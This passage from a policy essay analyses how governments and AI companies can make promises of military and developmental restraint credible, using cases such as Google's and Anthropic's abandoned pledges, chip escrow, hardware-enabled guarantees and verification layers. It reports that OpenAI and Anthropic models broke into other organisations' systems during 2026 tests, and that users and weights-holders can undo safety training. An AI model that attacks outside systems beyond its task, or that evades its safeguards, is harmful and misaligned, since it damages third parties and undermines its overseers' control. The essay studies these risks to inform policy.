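For a while the promise cost Google business. The company let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

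On 4 February 2025, about six years and eight months after making the pledge, Google removed the list. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Sundar Pichai was chief executive both when Google made the promise and when Google dropped it, so a change of leader can't explain the reversal. He and his colleagues may have changed their minds about military work, and the war in Ukraine gave them reason to. But commercial pressure explains at least as much. Competitors were winning defence contracts, and the market for military AI was growing. The employees who had forced the promise had also lost much of their leverage. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed dozens of workers who had protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

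This is close to a power shift as the theory describes it. The gain from breaking the promise grew while the penalty shrank, though here the penalty came from the company's own staff. Unlike a rising state, Google seems to have been worried about falling behind.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, made a more ambitious promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It said it would stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. The company could amend the policy itself, and no outsider could force it to pause. By October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead dangerously without equivalent ones.

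Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise two years and five months after Anthropic made it. The company now publishes plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

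The first reason is a case of vague wording, or at least of thresholds that nobody could measure well. The last is hard to separate from commercial pressure, because a company that fears being overtaken would be bad for the world also has its own interests to protect. Dario Amodei led Anthropic throughout, but its type could still have shifted, since a fast-growing company can come to care more about growth. However, outsiders would expect the same decision from leaders whose aims had not changed but whose competitors had sped up. A change in relative position therefore explains the case best, and the sender was again the one worried about falling behind.

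The remaining part of Anthropic's promise applies when the company is well ahead, which is unusual given the power shift problem. A rival who believed the new version might find it more reassuring on this point than the old one. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has such a lead, and the new version is no harder to amend than the old one.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work anyway, after each discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

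| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at preparing its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities | Length not stated |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
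| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, after a further incident on 20 September | No end date announced |

The dates of the August pauses come from the companies' own posts, and the date of the September pause comes from the Press Trust of India's description of OpenAI's report. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it isn't clear whether or when it resumed. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

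These costs were real, because a company in a close race gave up time it could not get back. But they were mostly sunk costs. On 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

The pauses are weaker evidence of a company's type than they look. A careless company would also have had strong reasons to stop after its software had attacked other organisations, such as limiting lawsuits and avoiding regulation. If 95 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones would pause after such an attack, seeing a pause would raise an observer's confidence that the company is careful from 50 to only 54 per cent. A pause that did not follow an embarrassing incident would be stronger evidence. Even a very careful company may belong to a country that intends to dominate its rivals.

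Chinese experts have opposed American companies' calls for restraint, which shows how a rival may respond to them. On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published essays in favour of a more cautious pace. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, answered at a forum in Hong Kong that week that development mattered more than anything else. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests.

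They were rejecting advice to slow down rather than doubting a promise, and they don't speak for the Chinese government. Both still wanted safety controls, and Gong proposed requiring developers to report incidents as airlines do. But his remark about interests is the usual objection to cheap talk. The companies were calling for restraint while their government was tightening chip controls and its president was rejecting international rules, so there was no joint signal of the kind CSET had recommended in 2023.

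## How a commitment to restraint can be made to last

Governments and companies would lose little by breaking the pledges they have made about AI so far, and most of those pledges would bind a later leader only weakly. Patell and Guest describe stronger measures that the United States could take, from diplomacy and new laws to weapons that cannot fire first. No government seems to have adopted any of them to reassure a rival. The measures also solve different problems, since a law that slows down a new president does not reduce a temptation that has grown tenfold, and a bigger bond does not make the next president more restrained.

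### Renewing the promise

A state can ease doubts about its future leaders by repeating its signal. In an earlier example, a receiver began 95 per cent confident that a state's government was restrained. It saw a 10 per cent chance each period that the government would change from restrained to aggressive or the reverse, so its confidence fell to 65 per cent after five periods. Now suppose the state makes a gesture every period that 90 per cent of restrained governments and 30 per cent of aggressive ones would make. The receiver's confidence falls to 86 per cent between gestures, and each new gesture raises it back to about 95. If a government skips the gesture, confidence drops to 47 per cent, which gives the receiver an early warning that the government may have become aggressive.

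States can seldom keep repeating a gesture this strong, since they can't scrap the same missiles twice. Diplomacy is much easier to repeat. Patell and Guest value it partly because regular talks provide fresh evidence against a change of aims and let the sender find out, before it is too late, whether the rival believes it. But talks require almost no sacrifice. If restrained governments are only 1.2 times as likely as aggressive ones to keep them up, the receiver's confidence after five periods is 75 per cent. Talks held today are also weak evidence of how the same officials would behave with overwhelming power.

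A president could also give important posts to people who have spent their careers defending other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest single out the officials who oversee the Pentagon's Special Access Programs. A president gives up little by making such appointments, so they are weak evidence of a commitment to restraint. Foreign governments may not know what these officials believe, and a later president can replace them, although a purge would be visible.

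### Laws that slow a reversal

A law can outlast the people who passed it. A later government that wants to abandon the commitment has to break the law or repeal it, and repeal takes time and happens in public.

American law on the use of force leaves large gaps. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses limited force without approval from Congress must report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Presidents have found ways around such limits. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", and the first Trump administration argued in 2018 that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

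Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it, or even get its approval, before a first strike, which they define as an attack, nuclear or not, that aims to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording of such a requirement would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill on consultation, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. An AI-run cyberattack that crippled a rival in an afternoon might not be covered, because it could be too short and involve no members of the armed forces.

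Covert action is harder to control. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving a covert operation and before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and can keep the full committees uninformed after 180 days by reasserting that the circumstances are extraordinary. If the president gives no prior notice, the law requires a report "in a timely fashion" but sets no deadline. Patell and Guest would set one, remove the 180-day exception and inform more committees.

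They also propose a change to Special Access Programs. The Secretary of Defense can waive normal reporting for some programmes, so that only a few leaders and staff of the relevant congressional committees know about them. The Pentagon could stop using these waivers for weapons derived from AI, but the next secretary could bring them back, so a ban passed by Congress would last longer.

How much such laws help depends on whether Congress would resist. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the next president will want to exploit an advantage. If Congress would agree in 30 per cent of those cases, requiring its consent cuts the danger to 3 per cent. But voters often elect a like-minded president and Congress on the same day. If that Congress would agree in 80 per cent of cases, the danger is still 8 per cent.

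Secret reporting has another weakness as a signal, because it informs Congress, not the rival. Beijing would benefit only if members of Congress objected, withheld money or leaked. Open debate over a repeal would give a rival a more useful warning.

### Bonds that grow with the gain

None of these measures changes what a much stronger state could win. To deal with a power shift, the state can stake something whose value grows with its possible gains. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the stake as the economy grows. They also consider assets that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. These would keep their value, but an aggressive government seems unlikely to give up world dominance to recover them.

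A state must add to its bond before the gain from breaking its commitment grows larger than the bond. Suppose a state has posted a bond of 60 and could gain 50 by exploiting its advantage this year, and that the gain doubles every year. The state needs to raise its bond to at least 100 before the year ends. If a newly aggressive government refuses, the rival finds out while the bond of 60 still deters that government. If the agreement instead lets the state add to the bond after the gain has grown, an aggressive government can wait until it could gain 100 and forfeit only 60.

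This works only while power grows at a fairly predictable pace. If a breakthrough raises the gain from 50 to 200 in a month, an annual payment comes too late. The state could stake 200 from the start, but few legislatures would approve that much for a breakthrough that might never happen.

### AI chips as hostages

The two sides in any escrow arrangement must decide when the sender gets its property back. If the date is fixed in advance, an aggressive state can wait for it and then attack. Patell and Guest's most interesting solution is for the United States to keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. It would not need the chips back, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

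Patell and Guest don't name a country to host the chips. A close ally of the United States might not dare to act against it. China would, but it might seize the chips on a pretext or try to copy the models running on them. A neutral country that also feared American dominance would be a better choice, if it could withstand American pressure.

How well the stake deters exploitation depends on how likely the host is to act in time. If the chips are worth 100 to the United States and the host has a 60 per cent chance of acting in time, the expected penalty is 60, which is enough to deter exploitation worth 50 but not 80.

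A dominant state might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the data centres at the same time. This makes an attack harder, but a state that could overwhelm a nuclear power might also be able to seize a few data centres.

One advantage of chips over money is that losing them would directly reduce the state's AI capacity. But the state might use the chips abroad to design a weapon and then no longer need them. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones, and a later government could stop.

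### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes exploiting an advantage impossible or very difficult. In principle, it addresses shifts in both power and type, because a government that grew stronger or developed worse intentions would still be unable to exploit the advantage.

One version of the commitment would change the AI systems themselves. Developers write model specifications, documents that describe how they want a system to behave, and train the system to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications. The United States has already promised such respect in the UN Charter. An AI system trained this way would refuse to help plan an attack that threatened another state's survival.

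This would be an easy and mildly useful public statement of intent, but it is much too weak at present to serve as a guarantee. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can easily undo this kind of training. A government that wanted to break its promise would probably have that access. Patell and Guest therefore also propose rules inside government, such as public procedures for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes a safeguard, and strict limits on who can use the altered model. These rules would make the promise harder to break, but officials could abolish them.

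A more ambitious version would build the limits into weapons. Patell and Guest borrow Drexler's 1980s idea of an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. They point out that some American nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, although these locks restrain individuals, not the government.

Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, or the state could still attack with its other weapons. Rivals would need to confirm that the locks were real and that no unlocked replacements existed. The weapons would also have to recognise an attack correctly, even though the owner might fake one to unlock them and a rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler limit, such as disabling a missile that enters a particular country's airspace, requires only that the weapon detect its own location.

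Even a purely defensive weapon can help an attacker. A missile defence fires only at incoming missiles, but it could protect a country from retaliation after that country had struck first with other weapons. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list advanced missile defence among the technologies that would undermine nuclear deterrents. A useful agreement would therefore have to limit some defensive weapons as well.

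Drexler is more hopeful in *Coercive Cooperation*. He argues that advanced AI would make it possible to design and deploy defensive systems on a huge scale, with checks that show each side what it needs to know while protecting the other side's remaining secrets. Arms makers and intelligence agencies would still have work, since much of the technology would carry over. He would press a reluctant rival to accept this arrangement, mainly by warning it about the dangers of continuing the race. But if defence on this scale requires very advanced AI, it may not exist until after the period when a rival is deciding whether to attack.

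### Automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would punish the state automatically. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, a switch could cut power to important military data centres.

The snapback procedure in the Iran agreement is a partial precedent. The old sanctions returned by default, so no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to stop them. This would be valuable against a dominant state, which would probably have a veto in any body that judged it. The legal trigger worked automatically in 2025, but enforcement still depended on governments, and Russia and China called the return of sanctions legally void. Patell and Guest leave open whether to include a way of stopping the penalty. A dominant state might abuse it, but without it a false alarm could be disastrous.

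A switch on a power supply would not depend on governments in this way, so its errors would matter more. Suppose two independent sensor systems watch for a first strike. Each has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real strike and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the life of the agreement.

| Rule for triggering the penalty | Chance of punishing a real strike | Chance of a false alarm | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 50 |
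|---|---|---|---|
| Either system is enough | 99% | 9.75% | 51 |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.25% | 62 |

Requiring both systems to agree means a somewhat larger penalty, but it makes false alarms about 40 times less likely. The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently. But a rival that learned to forge the evidence could probably fool both, and it would have a strong motive to do so if that would shut down America's military computers.

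### How a rival could check

A guarantee reassures a rival only if the rival can verify it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to confirm that a state uses AI chips as it has declared and has no large undeclared uses. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and describes six ways of checking.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
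|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors compare declared work with a data centre's total activity | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
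| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | It is difficult to prove the findings to third parties |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large AI projects with considerable confidence. The three layers of verification that rely on people could start fairly soon, but states could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Baker and colleagues based their working paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, on existing research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on trials of a complete system. Seven months later, Patell and Guest still described the necessary technologies as relatively nascent.

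Several imperfect layers of detection can be reliable in combination. The real probabilities are unknown, but if each of the six layers had an even chance of exposing a secret project and they worked independently, together they would have a 98 per cent chance. If a dishonest chip supplier defeated all three technical layers, the chance would fall to about 88 per cent.

Verifying restraint is also harder than verifying most of the rules that Baker and colleagues have in mind. Inspectors may be able to confirm that a model used less than a certain amount of computing power. It is much harder to confirm that no American AI system would help to dominate China, because that is a claim about everything those systems might do. Inspectors would also have to consider what the systems invent, since a model that refused to design weapons could still discover a new material or manufacturing method that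 engineers later used in one.

Poor verification can be dangerous in itself. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states watching each other's AI projects might miss a decisive advance or mistake normal work for a threat. The warning is about states that plan to sabotage each other, but a rival deciding whether to trust a promise of restraint could make the same mistakes.

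### Rules built into chips

Some researchers want to use AI chips to enforce an agreement as well as to monitor compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could verify what the chip was doing and, if the parties wished, block certain uses.

Aarne and Petrie explain why limits enforced by hardware could outlast a change of government. The devices would accept new rules only if all or a large share of the participating states approved them with cryptographic signatures, so a new president could not cancel the rules by decree. A country able to make its own chips could replace the restricted ones, but only gradually, which would give other states time to react. Under a weaker agreement, in which chips only report what they do, a state could stop the reporting at any moment.

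It is hard to write rules that a chip can apply. A chip can count calculations, but Aarne and Petrie admit that it could hardly detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. An army might also replace the restricted processors in its weapons when war began. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, and early versions may not be very secure.

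Even if the restrictions worked, they might block useful research because it had possible military uses. Whoever controlled the approval process would also have great power over everyone else's computers, so Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any act of enforcement.

### The next generation of systems

AI systems already help build their successors, so a guarantee about today's system is worth little if that system helps build one without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider a chain of guarantees, in which each system would help develop a successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee.

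Small errors would accumulate along such a chain. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on the guarantee intact, the guarantee would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. If progress were fast, ten generations could pass in a short time. The state could also start a separate line of development outside the chain, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden projects.

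A guarantee that nobody can remove could be dangerous even if it worked. Many safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI system's goals if something goes wrong, and such a guarantee would deliberately take away part of that ability. The same technique could preserve badly chosen or malicious rules. A rule to respect sovereignty, for example, might stop a future system from helping to prevent a genocide, and nobody could easily correct the mistake. (Patell and Guest raise the general danger, and the example is only an illustration.) This seems a good reason to prefer rules that several governments can change together over rules that nobody can change.

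### Keeping the balance instead

A state that never gains a decisive advantage doesn't have to promise not to use one. Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing to superintelligence is also an argument for not creating the power shift at all. Less drastically, rivals could agree to limit how far any of them gets ahead.

Aarne and Petrie list several ways to make a commitment to restraint last. States could cap the computing power used to train a model or the total amount in their data centres. They could share their leading models or develop them in a joint project. Each bloc could also hold a veto over the other's chips, which would need a licence from both sides to keep running. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely use this veto, but that a lagging state could use the threat of it to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

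Caps on computing power don't stop people from finding better algorithms, and a state with more chips could use its AI systems to find them faster. Sharing a model doesn't equalise power if one country can run ten times as many copies. A veto over another country's data centres might cause the crisis it is meant to prevent.

The two sides would also disagree about which promise they wanted. A leading state would much rather keep its lead and promise to respect its rivals' sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie argue that a lagging state should be wary of this offer, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it could be too far behind to have much to bargain with. It may therefore demand a balance of power while it still has some leverage.

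Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI. Civilian and military systems are so similar that inspectors would have to examine each country's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their access to markets. This would make a later limit easier to check, though it would not itself limit anyone's power.

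Chadefaux's 2011 model of bargaining over power suggests why a rising state might accept a limit. In the earlier worked example, the rising state's chance of winning a war went from 30 to 70 per cent, and its rival attacked. Suppose the rising state agreed to stop at 54 per cent and made the largest concession it would accept to avoid war. Its rival would then do no better by attacking, and the rising state would get 4 from peace instead of 2 from war. It would not have to hold back later, because it would be taking no more than its limited power allowed. This works only if both sides can measure power and detect secret growth, problems that verification has not yet solved for AI.

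### A promise with an end date

Rivals may tolerate an advantage they expect to be brief. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a dominant state will exploit its position, and that its rival can accept a total risk of 10 per cent. A three-year lead carries a total risk of about 9 per cent, but a ten-year lead carries about 26 per cent.

Patell and Guest suggest that an escrow agreement could return the assets a set time after the United States reached a certain level of AI development. In the meantime, the two sides could negotiate about the future international order, or the rival could catch up. Some governments may already be counting on any American lead being short. The political scientist Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China might let the United States reach artificial general intelligence first, then copy the technology and use it better.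 A government with this plan would have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to bomb them.

But a leader about to lose its advantage, like the declining state in Powell's argument, may prefer to use it while it still can. The risk of exploitation may therefore be highest near the end of the lead, which an average of 3 per cent a year would hide. So an escrow agreement should probably return the assets only after the rival has caught up, because returning them on a fixed date could free the leader just when it was most tempted.

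### The American debate in 2026

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr argues that the United States and China should formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would combine this promise with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all a society that could withstand attacks and accidents. He rejects the threats of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of targets involved without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike.

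The promise Mazarr proposes would bind the side that fears falling behind. Powell's argument implies that this promise would be hard to believe if a large shift in power were coming, because that side would have the most reason to attack. Mazarr considers such a shift unlikely because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields. If so, the two countries would have time to renew their promises and correct mistakes. He concedes that one dramatic threshold could change everything, and that leaders might act on a mistaken belief that it had been reached.

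Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first. They would add new ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and they want a strategy that can work however fast AI develops. Their strategy therefore depends less than Mazarr's on a forecast of gradual progress.

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, also argues for "restraint", but by this it means a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. Lonergan and Jensen think China's pursuit of AI need not threaten the United States, which nuclear deterrence already protects. A smaller American presence near China might reassure Beijing. But Lonergan and Jensen also want lighter regulation and heavy investment to build up American AI power, and they offer no way to limit what a later government could do with it.

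Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the bluntest case against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect that China would break any agreement while American law would force the United States to obey it, as they think happened with Germany after Versailles and with the Soviet Union. They add, in a section they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote, that inspectors cannot usefully count computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals advanced chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.

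Their distrust of verification has some basis, since the technical methods are unfinished. But they also want Washington to control chips already in circulation, and a government that could trace chips that well could also help verify a limit on them. They cite China's interest in international rules as evidence that it plans to cheat and to slow a competitor that is ahead. But a state that is behind would want such rules even if it intended to follow them, so China's interest is weak evidence that it would cheat.

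Most of Patell and Guest's proposals also don't depend on Chinese compliance or require the United States to slow down. They bind only the United States, which raises a different objection, that it would be giving something away for nothing. Patell and Guest answer that it would be getting a lower risk of war in return. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. But they worry that once a state can bind itself, rivals may press it for further promises that it should refuse.

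Whether measures to make restraint last are worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a preventive war is. If a package of measures costs 1 unit and lowers the chance of a war costing 100 units from 3 to 1 per cent, it saves 2 units on average and is worth having. If the chance was only half a per cent to begin with, even a package that removed the risk entirely would save only 0.5 units, less than it cost. Diplomacy and better laws on covert action cost little enough to make sense at fairly low levels of risk. Giving chips to a foreign government or building a kill switch into military data centres would make sense only if war became much more likely.
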